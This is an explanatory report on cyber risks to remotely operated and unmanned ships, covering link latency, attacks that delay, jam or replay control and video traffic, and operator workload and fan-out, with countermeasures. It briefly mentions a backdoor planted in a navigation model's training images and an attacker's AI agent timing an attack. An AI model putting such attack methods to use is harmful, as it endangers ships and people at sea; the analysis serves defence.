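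Crewed and unmanned ships differ most when they lose communications. For a crew, the loss is a serious inconvenience. An unmanned ship travelling at 12 knots would cover 360 nautical miles in 30 hours, with nobody able to see what it was doing or stop it. If it stopped instead, it might sit for those 30 hours in the Strait of Gibraltar, where about 300 ships pass every day.

Engine protection brings back the problem of the forced stop. If the engine shuts down whenever cooling is poor, it will survive the attack, but an intruder can stop the ship by reducing the cooling slightly. A crew could open the cooling valve and restart the engine. An unmanned ship would need an expensive spare pump or second engine that the intruder could not reach, or it would have to wait for someone to arrive by boat.

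Boarding an unmanned ship would also be harder. The first boarding took four days, and somebody has to look after a loaded tanker while specialists disconnect its computers. Under the MASS Code, the master should be aboard whenever anyone else is, so the owner would have to send a master out with the investigators.

#### The other ships

The second ship the Americans boarded was the gas tanker Kohaku, according to the news site Cybernews, but officials have not named it. By September, officials were tracking threats to nearly 20 vessels around the world.

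In a third case, the crew of the gas carrier Vivit Africa LNG told the trade publication Splash247 that attackers had briefly controlled its steam-pressure and safety-valve systems near Gibraltar. They also said that, in the Adriatic, compromised pressure controls had created a risk of explosion. *The Tanker Cyberattacks* compares these unverified claims with other accounts. The Italian Coast Guard knew of a malfunction in the cargo-monitoring systems but could not identify its cause, and Kongsberg, which supplied the ship's automation, said it was too early to draw conclusions. The ship turned back towards Spain without delivering its cargo.

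This crew was close to the equipment and still could not tell whether the cause was a fault or an attack. A remote operator would have even less evidence. Turning back made sense in either case, and an operator ashore could do the same as long as the steering and engine still worked.

Hackers may have entered the VL Prosperity through a common brand of network-security device used on ships and in ports. On 4 September the Coast Guard and FBI warned that state-backed hackers were exploiting weaknesses in these devices, and Holt reports that passwords and other credentials for 74,000 of them had leaked. The agencies did not say whether hackers had entered the VL Prosperity this way. Any unmanned ship that used the same devices would have the same weakness, with nobody aboard to unplug them.

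### Letting the controller recover by itself

Some interference is too fast for any operator to correct. If an intruder swings the rudder order back and forth every few seconds, the ship will weave before a person ashore can react, even over a link with no delay. Several researchers have therefore tried to make the controller resist such interference automatically.

*On Cyber Vulnerability of MASS* (2024) simulates an intruder who enters the ship's control system and adds a repeating false signal to its rudder controller. The simulation removes the disturbance with two standard tools, a PID regulator and a Kalman filter. The regulator sets the rudder according to how far the ship is off its heading, how long it has been off and how quickly the error is changing. The filter is software that estimates a system's true state from noisy readings.

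A Kalman filter predicts what should happen next, compares the prediction with a reading and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading:

*new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction)*

The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the filter gives each new reading. Suppose the ship is heading due west, at 270 degrees, and the gain is 0.2. If the compass then reads 280 degrees, the estimate moves only to 272. If the next reading is 260, the estimate goes back to 269.6. The two readings differ by 20 degrees, but the estimate moves by less than three between them, so the rudder hardly responds.

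This simple filter does not reject a steady false reading. If the reading stays at 280 degrees, the filter's estimate will reach 278.9 after ten readings, and the autopilot will then turn the ship almost nine degrees to the left to correct an error that does not exist. Designers can add a check for steady errors, but the check needs a second source for the heading, as an operator would.

The published simulations mostly avoid this difficulty. Astrov and Bauk used a mathematical model of Nymo, a 2.5-metre Estonian catamaran, to test a Kalman filter against interference with its thrusters. *Exploring Simulation Methods to Counter Cyber-Attacks on the Steering Systems* (2025) compares three controllers on the same vessel as it turns to a heading of 45 degrees. The attack is random noise added to the steering signal. An ordinary PID controller performed worst, adding an adaptive filter improved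 it, and a neural-network controller kept the smoothest and most accurate course.

These are encouraging results for a small boat under random interference, but the 2025 simulation left out wind, waves and current. Random noise is also easier to withstand than a deliberate attack, because it pushes the boat left about as often as right, while someone trying to run the container ship aground would push it steadily one way. An intruder who can reprogram the rudder controller may also be able to switch off the filter, unless the filter runs on a separate computer.

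Automatic recovery could delay the human response. If the controller cancels the interference well, the ship stays on course and the operator sees nothing unusual, but the intruder is still in the system and can try something else. The controller should therefore alert the operator when its corrections are much larger than wind and waves would require. It can then keep the ship steady while the operator checks whether the ship is on the right course and somebody else removes the intruder.

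## Latency: how much time the human has

While an operator works out what is wrong, the ship keeps moving. Latency, the delay between an event or command at one end of a link and its arrival at the other, accounts for only part of the time before the ship responds. Someone or something has to detect the problem, the warning has to reach the shore, the operator has to assess it, the command has to travel back, and the ship has to turn or slow down:

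*total time = detection + transmission to shore + assessment + transmission back + ship's response*

*distance run = speed × total time*

Suppose the container ship is making 12 knots, or 6.2 metres a second, when its navigation software loses track of a ferry ahead. A separate program detects the unmarked radar echo after five seconds and alerts the operator. The operator takes one to two minutes to assess it, which is how long the students in the Storfjorden experiment had to judge a manoeuvre. The slow mobile link adds 0.68 seconds in all. The ship then needs about a minute to turn 20 degrees, the time Sasaki and Okazaki measured on a 50-metre training ship in 2017 and reported in *Development of Telexistence on a Ship by Using Satellite Communication*. A longer ship would probably turn no faster.

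| Stage | Time | Distance run at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 s | 31 m |
| Transmission, both ways | 0.68 s | 4 m |
| Human assessment | 60–120 s | 370–740 m |
| Ship's response | 60 s | 370 m |
| Total | about 126–186 s | about 780–1,150 m |

A link twice as fast would save two metres. An operator who decided 15 seconds sooner would save more than 90.

Even the slower operator has time to spare if the ferry is due to cross two kilometres ahead, but if it is due to cross 500 metres ahead, the container ship will reach its path in 81 seconds. The student who intervened fastest in Storfjorden took 15 seconds to do so, and would have finished the turn only as the ship reached that path. The simulator study *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* set some participants a limit of 20 seconds, and the container ship would travel 123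 metres in that time. An operator who is already busy with another ship will start even later.

For a single decision, then, the person's response time matters far more than the delay on the link. The link matters if it fails, or if the operator steers by hand over it, because each correction then needs another exchange. In the 2017 trial, an officer on the bridge gave rudder orders by voice, and a helmsman at the other end of a satellite link carried them out. For safety, the helmsman was in another room on the same ship. Speech recognition, the satellite and a synthetic voice added about 1.5 seconds each way. A 20-degree turn takes several rudder orders, and with this delay it took 80 seconds and overshot by 2.8 degrees. Sasaki and Okazaki then let the ship's computer move the rudder as soon as it recognised an order, without waiting for the helmsman, and the turn took 60 seconds and overshot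 by one degree. The delay of about three seconds had added 20 seconds to the turn because it recurred with every order.

### Why fine control suffers first

Someone who steers by hand sees the ship swing off its heading, moves the rudder, watches the result and corrects again. If a correction arrives late enough, the ship is already swinging back, and the rudder pushes it further the way it is going. The swings then grow instead of dying away. Control engineers estimate how much delay such a loop can take with a simple formula:

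*tolerable delay = phase margin ÷ control frequency*

The control frequency is how quickly the loop corrects errors. Engineers measure it in radians per second, and one full swing out and back is about 6.28 radians. The phase margin is how much further the corrections can lag before they start to enlarge the swing. It is also measured in radians, so a margin of 0.785 radians is an eighth of a swing.

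Keeping a large ship on its heading takes only slow corrections. At a control frequency of 0.05 radians per second, a full swing takes about two minutes, and the delay limit is an eighth of that, or about 16 seconds. Steering past a quay by camera takes much faster corrections. At 2 radians per second, a swing takes about three seconds, so the limit is only 0.4 seconds. These values are illustrative, and a real ship's would depend on its size, speed and load. The formula gives the delay at which control breaks down. A ship with a 15-second delay would already weave badly, so a designer should allow only a fraction of the 16 seconds.

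On these figures, the slow mobile link's 0.68-second delay would be short enough for keeping a heading but too long for steering past the quay.

Bauer, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delays and Bandwidth Restrictions on Remote Operations*, looked for the point where manual control fails. They put a small computer into the cable between an experienced operator and an underwater vehicle in a test tank, and made the connection worse step by step while the operator manoeuvred around a target. With 100 milliseconds of added delay, the operator could still control the vehicle. The sonar picture deteriorated from 200 milliseconds and was useless at 400. From 500 milliseconds the operator had only rough control, and above one second almost none.

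The researchers, from Fraunhofer and the German Aerospace Center, call these results preliminary. The tests used one operator and relied on impressions instead of measured errors. A small underwater vehicle responds much faster than a cargo ship, so the same limits probably apply to a ship only when it is manoeuvring close to something.

Cranes fall somewhere in between. In *Evaluating Graphical User Interfaces for Handling Latency in Remote Crane Operation*, Fahlén, Sitompul and Lindell had 20 people stack ten containers with a simulated port crane. The task took an average of 315 seconds without delay, 425 seconds with a delay of 500 milliseconds and 495 seconds with a delay of 800 milliseconds. People who operate machines over a slow link tend to make one movement and wait to see the result before making the next. That works with a crane, which stands still between movements, but a ship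 that nobody is steering carries on for hundreds of metres.

An operator can tolerate a much longer delay if the vehicle does the fine control itself. In December 2022, Hegarty, Omerdic and colleagues controlled an underwater vehicle off the south coast of Ireland from a computer in County Sligo (*A Practical Comparison of GEO and LEO Satellite Communication Systems*, 2023). The operator could change its heading in one-degree steps and its depth in ten-centimetre steps, even over a link with a delay of 627 milliseconds, at which Bauer's operator would have had only rough control. The vehicle's own software carried out each change and held it steady, so the delay did not affect its stability.

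### What current links deliver

Hegarty and colleagues ran their test over two kinds of satellite. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of 35,786 kilometres, while Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550. A message and its reply cross the distance between the ground and the satellite four times in total, which at the speed of light takes at least 477 milliseconds by geostationary satellite and 7 by Starlink. The delays measured from the same ship on the same afternoon were 627 milliseconds by geostationary satellite and 91 by Starlink. Routers and networks on the ground account for much of the delay beyond the minimums, and an extra phone hotspot may have slowed the Starlink connection.

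Newer studies have measured shorter delays. *FjordLink* (Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel, 2025) reports four months of measurements of Starlink and two 5G mobile networks from a research vessel in the Kiel Fjord. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan, 2026) reports measurements of Starlink from cabins on two cruise ships, one near the Bahamas and one in the Adriatic. *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel, 2025) describes the German Aerospace Center's trials of a complete remote-control system, with four cameras on a test vessel in a harbour.

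| Link | Typical round trip | Slow or failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Geostationary satellite, off Ireland | 627 ms | One outage in a day, 0.06% of the time |
| Starlink, off Ireland | 91 ms | Moisture in the antenna affected performance |
| Starlink, Kiel Fjord | 46 ms | 1 in 100 took over 82 ms |
| 5G, Kiel Fjord, first network | 38 ms | 1 in 100 took over 450 ms |
| 5G, Kiel Fjord, second network | 41 ms | 1 in 100 took over 1,376 ms |
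| Starlink, two cruise ships | 18–21 ms, to the ground gateway only | 44 outages in 84 hours; 364 in 132 hours |
| 5G, German harbour | about 335 ms, including message handling | No lost connection in three trials |
| LTE (4G), German harbour | about 680 ms, including message handling | One lost connection in two trials |

The harbour figures are much higher partly because Bokern and colleagues timed whole messages, including packing and unpacking at each end, while Denizer and colleagues timed small test packets. Requests in the harbour took about 280 milliseconds on 5G and 625 on LTE, and replies took about 54 on either. The time for a whole message matters more to an operator, and so does the video delay. In a car trial in Luxembourg, described in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving (2025)*, commands and replies travelled quickly enough for moderate to high speeds, but the delay between camera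 and screen was safe only for low speed.

Averages also don't show how bad a connection can get. In the Kiel Fjord, 5G was typically a little quicker than Starlink, but it deteriorated towards the edge of coverage. In the German harbour, the signal weakened near cranes and dry docks. The LTE connection failed when a second control-room client joined. Even with one client, the cameras lost 15 to 24 per cent of their data packets on LTE, compared with 3 to 5 per cent on 5G.

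Bokern and colleagues judged the delays against limits from Bureau Veritas, a classification society, of one second for control and 2.5 seconds for video. Both networks met these limits on average. The limits are reasonable for supervising a ship in open water, but seem generous for steering one into a berth by camera, given what happened to Bauer's operator with a half-second delay. IMO says the record accompanying a control centre's certificate should state the link performance that the flag state accepted. A flag state that accepted an average would learn little about how the link performs when an operator is most likely to need it.

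In the harbour, the mean request delay was 283 milliseconds over both an encrypted tunnel and a direct connection, so encrypting the link added no noticeable delay.

### Slowing, thinning and cutting the link

An attacker who cannot forge a command may still be able to delay a real one. *Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security (2021)* describes time-delay attacks, which hold back measurements or commands to destabilise a control system, and notes that they do not require massive resources. One method is to flood the network with other traffic. In experiments with connected cars, *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing (2026)* found that an attacker who could not alter control messages or their timestamps could still delay them by several hundred milliseconds to several seconds by flooding a roadside relay. In *A Cyber-HIL for Investigating Control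 Systems in Ship Cyber Physical Systems (2023)*, flooding also increased round-trip times and cut capacity on a laboratory model of a ship's control network.

Checking that a message is genuine does not protect against delay, because a late message is still genuine. Suppose the operator orders a turn to pass behind the ferry and the order arrives 40 seconds late. By then the ferry may have slowed, and the turn may point the container ship straight at it. The ship could reject any steering order more than two seconds old. That prevents the late turn, but the attacker can then block every order by delaying it for three seconds.

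The harm a delay does depends on the task. In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), a study of remote surgery, deliberate delays of well under a second made a simple block-moving exercise take about five times as long on average. The same delay would hardly matter to an operator who gives a ship one new heading every few minutes.

Irregular delay may be worse than steady delay, but the evidence conflicts. Bauer and colleagues found that ordinary variation made little difference to their operator. Fahlén and colleagues cite earlier work in which people adapted more easily to a constant delay than to a changing one. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots (2026)*, a survey of attacks on walking robots, cites an experiment in which irregular delay made people in virtual reality feel sick even though the average delay was acceptable. Bauer's result is weak evidence that operators could cope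 during an attack, because an attacker can make the variation much larger than normal.

#### Losing the picture first

An attacker can also reduce the bandwidth available for video without interfering with the commands. Bauer's underwater vehicle needed about 15 megabits per second. With less, commands still got through, but the video broke down and the operator could no longer control the vehicle. In the Kiel Fjord, the moving vessel's Starlink connection could upload 36 megabits per second on average, with a standard deviation of 14. At one standard deviation below the average, it could carry one such video feed but not two. An attacker would not have to remove much capacity to leave the operator without usable video.

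Replayed video is harder to notice than a frozen picture. The survey of walking robots describes a replay attack, in which an intruder records genuine data and sends it again, so that the operator's view stays the same while the robot does something else. A recorded minute of empty fjord could hide a ferry for most of the time an operator needs to assess an alert. As a defence, the control centre could send the ship a new random number every second, and the camera system could include it, with a digital signature, in the next frame. An old recording would carry the wrong number. The centre could also time the reply on its own clock to detect added delay without relying on the ship's clock.

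#### Cutting it altogether

Jamming is a cruder attack, in which the attacker transmits noise on the frequencies the link uses so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. The ship and the centre will both detect it, but the operator cannot control the ship until the link returns.

Links can also fail without an attack. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen unmanned US Navy vessels adrift off California and stopped their test for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). A cargo ship that kept going at 12 knots would cover nearly 12 nautical miles in that time. Starlink had also struggled in tests that April when the Navy controlled several vehicles at once.

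A second link helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Mobile networks work poorly far from the coast, while Starlink works poorly where something blocks the sky. When one of the cruise ships was beside a bridge in Dubrovnik, it lost its Starlink connection for about six seconds, until the terminal next switched satellites on schedule. A ship with both kinds of link would lose contact less often, and a jammer would have to block both to cut it off.

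#### Attacks that finish first

The digital part of an attack can be over before the operator has assessed it. Software can lock an account, change a setting or drop a connection in about a second, long before the ship begins to turn. If an operator takes 90 seconds to decide and the attacker disables the override after ten, the operator will be unable to carry out even the right decision. Nobody seems to have timed such an attack against the remote operator of a ship at sea, so this is an inference from the relative speeds of software and people.

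The attacker can also choose when to start. An intruder who has controlled the ship's software for a week can wait until a ferry is 500 metres ahead, when even the fastest student would have had no time to spare. Finding that moment would take hours of watching, and an AI agent with access to the track list could do this without the boredom a human attacker would face.

### Buying time, and what it costs

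Slowing down is the simplest remedy. At six knots instead of 12, the ship travels 370 metres during a two-minute assessment instead of 740, and in most places an unnecessary slowdown delays it by only a few minutes. But a loaded ship takes time to lose speed, and at very low speed the rudder loses much of its effect. The operator therefore has to slow the ship early, on fairly weak evidence, and will often do so unnecessarily.

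#### Showing the operator the future

A predictive display shows where the vehicle will be once the delayed commands take effect. It is attractive because it leaves the person in full control. The crane experiment tested one, a transparent "ghost" of the crane's lifting frame that moved as soon as the user pressed a key. With delays of 500 and 800 milliseconds, it did not significantly improve speed or accuracy, or reduce collisions. Seven of the 20 participants ranked it last. Some said it blocked their view or they confused it with the real frame.

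None of the participants worked as crane operators, and professionals might do better. All the delays were constant. A ship is slower than a crane and easier to predict a minute ahead. But if an attack falsified the ship's position, the ghost ship would also appear in the wrong place.

#### Sending a destination instead of a rudder angle

The operator can avoid most of the delay problem by telling the ship where to go and letting it steer. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation (2023)* compares the options for road vehicles. Delay impairs both direct control and shared control, which is safer because the vehicle checks each command for collisions before obeying. If the operator instead sends a whole path with speeds, delay does not affect how well the vehicle follows it, but no driver can draw a path quickly enough in traffic. This objection is weaker at sea, where an operator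 often has minutes. An earlier paper, *Vehicle Teleoperation (2022)*, proposes a compromise in which the operator sends a rapid series of positions and headings and the vehicle corrects for disturbances itself. The evidence for this method is a simulation of a road vehicle.

Switching from direct steering to waypoints because the link is slow has a serious drawback for a ship under attack. The ship can follow a rudder order without knowing where it is, but it needs its position to reach a waypoint. The switch therefore makes the ship depend again on satellite positioning, which the attacker may have falsified.

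A heading order avoids this. "Steer 290 degrees" needs only a working gyrocompass, which does not use satellites, and a ship can hold a heading through several seconds of delay. The operator still has to watch for wind and current, which can push the ship off course even when its heading is correct. When a false position is suspected, a heading order is probably the best compromise, because the ship makes the rapid steering corrections and the operator keeps the decision that the attacker is trying to influence.

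#### Deciding in advance

Some responses cannot wait for a message to reach the shore and come back, so the owner can authorise the ship to make them by itself under set conditions. Sasaki and Okazaki's computer did this on a small scale when it moved the rudder before the helmsman had acted. The helmsman then served as a check on that movement, as the computer compared the helmsman's rudder angle with the order and accepted it if the two agreed within one degree.

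Setting the conditions is hard. The terminals on the Adriatic cruise ship logged 364 outages in 132 hours, nearly three an hour, and most lasted about a second or less. If an unmanned ship waits ten seconds before responding, it will ignore most of these outages and travel only 62 metres before it acts. An attacker who learnt the limit could interrupt the link for nine seconds at a time, so the ship should also track the total time it has been without contact over several minutes.

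The ship can respond in steps. IMO's Code distinguishes a fallback state from a degraded state, in which one system is outside its design limits but the ship as a whole can still operate within the ship's limits. After ten seconds without contact, the container ship could treat the link as degraded and slow to six knots while its software kept clear of the ferries. After a minute, it could head for its waiting area. But nobody would be judging whether this plan suited the traffic in the fjord that evening.

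In some places no plan will be good enough. Research by MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, found that total failure of the data connection remains a critical concern, according to a Dutch official paper. Unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can keep it safely in position or on its track, a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse. That operator would still need time to assess the ferry, but could start by checking its surroundings directly.

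## Workload: how many ships one person can protect

The operator who had a minute or two to deal with the ferry was watching only one ship. Owners will usually want each operator to cover several, because replacing every watchkeeper aboard with one ashore would save little money. An operator covering several ships has too little to do during a long, uneventful watch, but an attack can suddenly create far more work than one person can handle.

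### Why quiet watches are a problem

"Ironies of automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem with having people supervise automatic machinery. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator must then handle the hardest moments without the practice that routine work would have provided. Between those moments, the operator has to watch for faults that rarely occur, which people are bad at. Better automation makes this worse because the operator has even less practice and even less reason to pay attention.

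Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects the same in remote operations centres. Operators who rarely intervene will lose their skills and their "ship sense", the feel for how a vessel is moving. Porathe doubts they could still steer entirely by hand and suggests they give the ship a heading and speed instead.

There is some support for this from a test of precise remote manoeuvring in MUNIN, a European project that developed a concept for an unmanned cargo ship between 2012 and 2015. The system did not meet its goal, even though experienced navigators took part. *D8.8*, the project's final report on its control centre (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015), attributes this mainly to the software's limited functions and the operators' unfamiliarity with how the ship handled. If a skilled navigator needs time to get to know a ship,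 an operator who steers each of six ships once a year will hardly know any of them.

Attention also fades quickly. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) describes a 1950 experiment in which people watched a clock for skipped seconds. Their performance fell sharply after about half an hour. In a 2018 maritime study with 12 participants, all but one of those without special training missed an automation failure that triggered no alarm. Managers may also find boredom harder to spot than overload, because bored and attentive operators both sit quietly when their displays show no problem.

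An intruder can exploit this just by waiting. Four hours into a quiet night, the operator may no longer have a clear idea of where each ship should be, and is then unlikely to take the radar range that would expose a false position.

### One ship or three

*Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* tested several of these worries together in a simulator experiment that varied five factors. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology recruited 32 people, some navigators and the others video gamers. Each participant dealt with a handover and then a takeover, and had to notice the second event unprompted.

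| What varied | The two settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamer or navigator | Both had useful skills, and neither group did better than the other |
| Quiet monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | It affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance |
| Number of ships | One or three | Performance was worse with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Performance was worse with 20 |
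| Decision support | With or without | Performance was worse without |

Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, as many as there were participants. This design is efficient for studying one factor at a time, because every participant's result counts towards every comparison. Results for particular combinations rest on far fewer people and are less reliable. In the 2023 preprint of the study, gamers had an advantage that depended on the number of ships and on decision support, but the published version concludes that neither group excelled. Neither version justifies replacing navigators with gamers, since two short interventions test only a small part of a navigator's job.

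The small effect of monitoring time may not hold over a full watch at sea, which commonly lasts four hours. The longest wait tested was 30 minutes, which is about when the people watching the clock began to fail. In the preprint, monitoring time mattered in combination with time pressure, which would make sense if a bored operator can catch up in a minute but not in 20 seconds.

None of the events was a cyberattack, so the participants had no reason to distrust their displays. The takeover always came after the handover, which had just reminded them that things could go wrong. Operators in the middle of an ordinary night would probably do worse.

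### From three ships to six

Arholm tested larger numbers of ships at MARIN, the Dutch research institute. Thirteen people with some experience of navigation watched one, three or six simulated ships in four half-hour sessions. Three of the sessions contained an incident: a vessel that broke the collision regulations, a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart, or a rudder failure. Arholm left audible alarms out of the control station so that participants would not rely on them. The participants rated their own workload and awareness.

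| Ships | Workload (higher is worse) | Loss of awareness (higher is worse) | Mean reaction time | Mean closest approach to the other vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.80 | 1.82 | 37 s | 0.30 nautical miles |
| Three | 2.58 | 2.55 | 25 s | 0.48 nautical miles |
| Six | 2.66 | 2.61 | 52 s | 0.32 nautical miles |

Participants with six ships reported significantly more work and less awareness than those with one. Most of the change came between one ship and three. The differences in reaction time and passing distance were not statistically significant, but with only four or five people in each group, only very large differences would have been. The experiment therefore does not show whether six ships are too many.

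An operator's assurance that they can manage six ships is weak evidence that they can. In the study, participants who felt more aware of the situation also thought they had performed better, but they did not keep significantly further from other vessels.

Where the operator looks also matters when one person supervises several ships. In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023), eight experienced navigators and traffic-service operators supervised a recorded crossing of the Oslofjord by three cargo ships. At one point, a leisure boat and one of the ships were on a collision course for almost two and a half minutes. Five of the six people with usable eye-tracking data concentrated on those two vessels. Less than a minute later, another of the three ships ran into the dock at 10 knots.

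The participants could not have prevented this, since they were watching a recording, but an attacker could use the same pattern by causing an obvious emergency on one ship to draw the operator's attention away from a less noticeable change of course on another. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) reports that an operator in a MUNIN trial with five participants missed an alarm because of tunnel vision and the distraction of several tasks.

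### The six-ship plan

MUNIN's designers planned on six ships per operator. In Arholm's account, the operator gives each ship five minutes of active attention in turn, then watches all six passively for 30 minutes.

Researchers who study people in charge of several robots call the number one person can manage the fan-out, and estimate it like this:

*ships per operator ≈ time a ship can be left alone ÷ time each ship needs + 1*

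If a ship can sail alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of the operator's attention, one operator can handle at most 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7 ships. While the first ship sails alone, the operator has time to attend to six others. MUNIN's figure of six is just below this limit.

Nobody in the project properly tested the six-ship hypothesis, and Arholm points out that the final report does not explain where the number came from. In the first two rounds of simulator trials, the researchers mainly studied single events on one ship. In a third round, in May 2015, they added several simultaneous alerts on one or two ships, with radio calls as a distraction. The participants coped fairly well, but MacKinnon and colleagues recorded the result as "inconclusive due to limited data analysis". They still concluded that the hypothesis "cannot be declined", which means only that the trials had not disproved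 it.

The plan was also meant for the open ocean. A team would board each MUNIN ship before it reached port, and Porathe writes that an operator would have fewer ships in complex waters and probably only one during mooring. The designers did not apply the figure of six ships per operator to places like a fjord full of ferries, so the project does not justify that workload there.

#### The same sum during an attack

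An attack changes both inputs to the estimate. A ship whose reported position may be false is perhaps safe for five minutes without supervision, during which it travels one nautical mile at 12 knots. Each check might take ten minutes, because the operator has to compare radar with the chart, call the traffic service and confirm that the ship has obeyed. The estimate becomes 5 ÷ 10 + 1 = 1.5, so one operator can protect one ship and give a second only half the attention it needs.

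More often, perhaps, only some of the ships will be in trouble. The same inputs give the share of an operator's time that each ship takes:

*share of time = time needed ÷ (time needed + time left alone)*

A quiet ship takes 5 ÷ 35, or 14 per cent, and a ship under attack takes 10 ÷ 15, or 67 per cent.

| Ships under attack, out of six | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| One | 1.38 |
| Two | 1.90 |
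| Six | 4.00 |

On these figures, an attack on one ship would overload an operator who was coping with six. The inputs are only illustrative, and the estimate overstates how many ships one person can handle, because it leaves out the time an operator takes to remember what each ship was doing. If that takes two minutes per visit, the quiet-water limit falls from 7 ships to 5.3, which is already below MUNIN's six.

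### When every ship needs help at once

Fan-out also assumes that the ships need the operator at different times. Suppose an operator has three ships, and the software on all three loses track of a vessel ahead at the same moment. An order from shore will help a ship only if it arrives within 60 seconds, and the operator needs 40 seconds to handle each ship. The operator finishes with the first ship after 40 seconds, the second after 80 and the third after 120, so only the first order arrives in time. If the operator spends more than 20 seconds deciding where to start, all three orders will be late.

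Without an attacker, such coincidences are rare. If each ship needs urgent help once a day at a random time, the chance that either of the other two will call during the 40 seconds the operator spends on the first is:

*2 × 40 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 0.0009*

That is less than one in a thousand, but the figure holds only if problems on different ships are independent. An attacker can cause them at the same time, so three ships per operator may be unsafe even if an owner could reasonably conclude otherwise from months of records.

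Ships that run the same software are especially exposed to this. They have the same weaknesses, take the same updates and often depend on the same maintenance firm, so an attacker who has worked out how to deceive one ship can deceive the others with little extra work. A backdoor in the training images would reach every ship that used the model, although the attacker would still have to put the trigger in front of each one. A false satellite signal could affect all the ships in a fjord without the attacker breaking into any of them.

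Crewed ships can share software too, but each has its own officer on watch, so if three are attacked at once, at least three people can respond in the same 60 seconds. When unmanned ships share one supervisor, the owner relies on that person to respond for all of them, and an attacker only has to overwhelm that person.

The operator can sometimes fix a problem on several ships at once if it has the same cause. If the operator realises that all three ships have the same false position, one order to ignore the satellite signal could take 40 seconds for the whole group. Slowing from 12 knots to six would also help, because each ship would have about 120 seconds instead of 60. An operator handling the ships one at a time would then finish with the third just as its time ran out. Owners could also install updates on one ship at a time, so that a poisoned update did not reach the whole fleet in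 a night. Using different software on each ship would reduce the shared risk further, but it would add to the operator's workload, because the operator would have to learn the behaviour and displays of several systems.

### Exhausting the operator

The 2023 risk analysis of European waterways lists exhausting the staff ashore as one of the attackers' goals, and this would not take many alerts. If an alert takes five minutes to check, 12 an hour will fill the operator's time. Spread over six ships, that is one alert per ship every half hour, so no single ship's record would look very strange. An attacker could cause these alerts with false AIS contacts, which require no access to any of the ships.

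An attacker can flood the operator with false alerts. An operator who checks every alert properly will have no time for anything else, one who hurries will start to miss things, and one who gives up will dismiss the real alert with the rest. Since most alarms would be false even without an attacker, the operator may mistake the flood for an unusually bad night. The attacker can repeat it for a week with almost no effort, then begin the real attack when the staff are tired and have learnt to expect false alarms.

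The control centre could treat a sudden rise in alerts as a warning in itself. It should present 12 false contacts of the same kind to the operator as one problem with AIS in the area, rather than as 12 vessels to investigate.

### What might reduce the load

#### Fewer ships and a reserve

Giving each person fewer ships is the remedy with the best evidence, since Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse with three ships than with one. It is also the most expensive remedy, and commercial practice is moving towards more ships per person. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the Norwegian company Massterly received approval in July 2025 to supervise one ship from shore and in October to supervise two per operator. In February 2026 it began a trial with three, the Yara Birkeland and two vessels that belong to the grocery company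 ASKO.

This expansion is careful and stepwise, but it does not show that one person can protect three unmanned ships. The chief engineer's job has moved ashore, while bridge crews remain aboard and keep the lookout. Kongsberg Maritime, which received DNV's approval in principle for the arrangement, lists power management, ballast water and deck machinery among the systems the engineer monitors. An unmanned ship would have no crew for the engineer to talk to, and Kenneth Vestly, who took the first shift with three ships, told Workboat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work".

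Keeping an operator in reserve costs less than giving each ship a permanent one. On the figures above, one extra person would be enough if one or two of six ships came under attack. Massterly has described a control room with three operators and a supervisor, and the supervisor could presumably help. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators for road vehicles, cites earlier research on the same problem, noting that when one vehicle in a group needs a takeover, the rest may need up to one extra operator each.

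People who join an incident late have to catch up. In the MUNIN trials, an operator facing a possible collision believed he could resolve it alone and admitted afterwards, "I called the captain late". The captain had to make the final decision while knowing less about the situation than anyone else. Man and colleagues note that there was no rule for when the operator had to ask for help.

A centre could avoid some of this by giving the quiet ships to the reserve operator and leaving the troubled one with the operator who already understands it. It could also transfer the quiet ships automatically as soon as one ship needs continuous attention, so that nobody has to admit to needing help. Neither measure would save the second and third ships in the 60-second example unless the reserve operator was already watching a screen.

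Porathe suggests planning shifts so that each operator alternates between several ships in open ocean and fewer in narrow or crowded waters. The ships' software would use the schedule to estimate how quickly an operator could respond. MUNIN's designers imagined a chain of centres around the world that handed ships from one to the next so that everyone worked in daylight. Both ideas are sensible responses to boredom and fatigue, but they remain proposals.

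#### Decision support and software that sorts alarms

Decision support improved performance in the Norwegian experiment, so it is worth having in a control room, but the benefit depends on good advice. Arholm describes a 1999 flight-simulation study in which people with an automated aid did worse overall than people without one, because they followed it when it failed, even though they had been trained not to trust it completely. During a cyberattack, the attacker may deliberately make the advice wrong.

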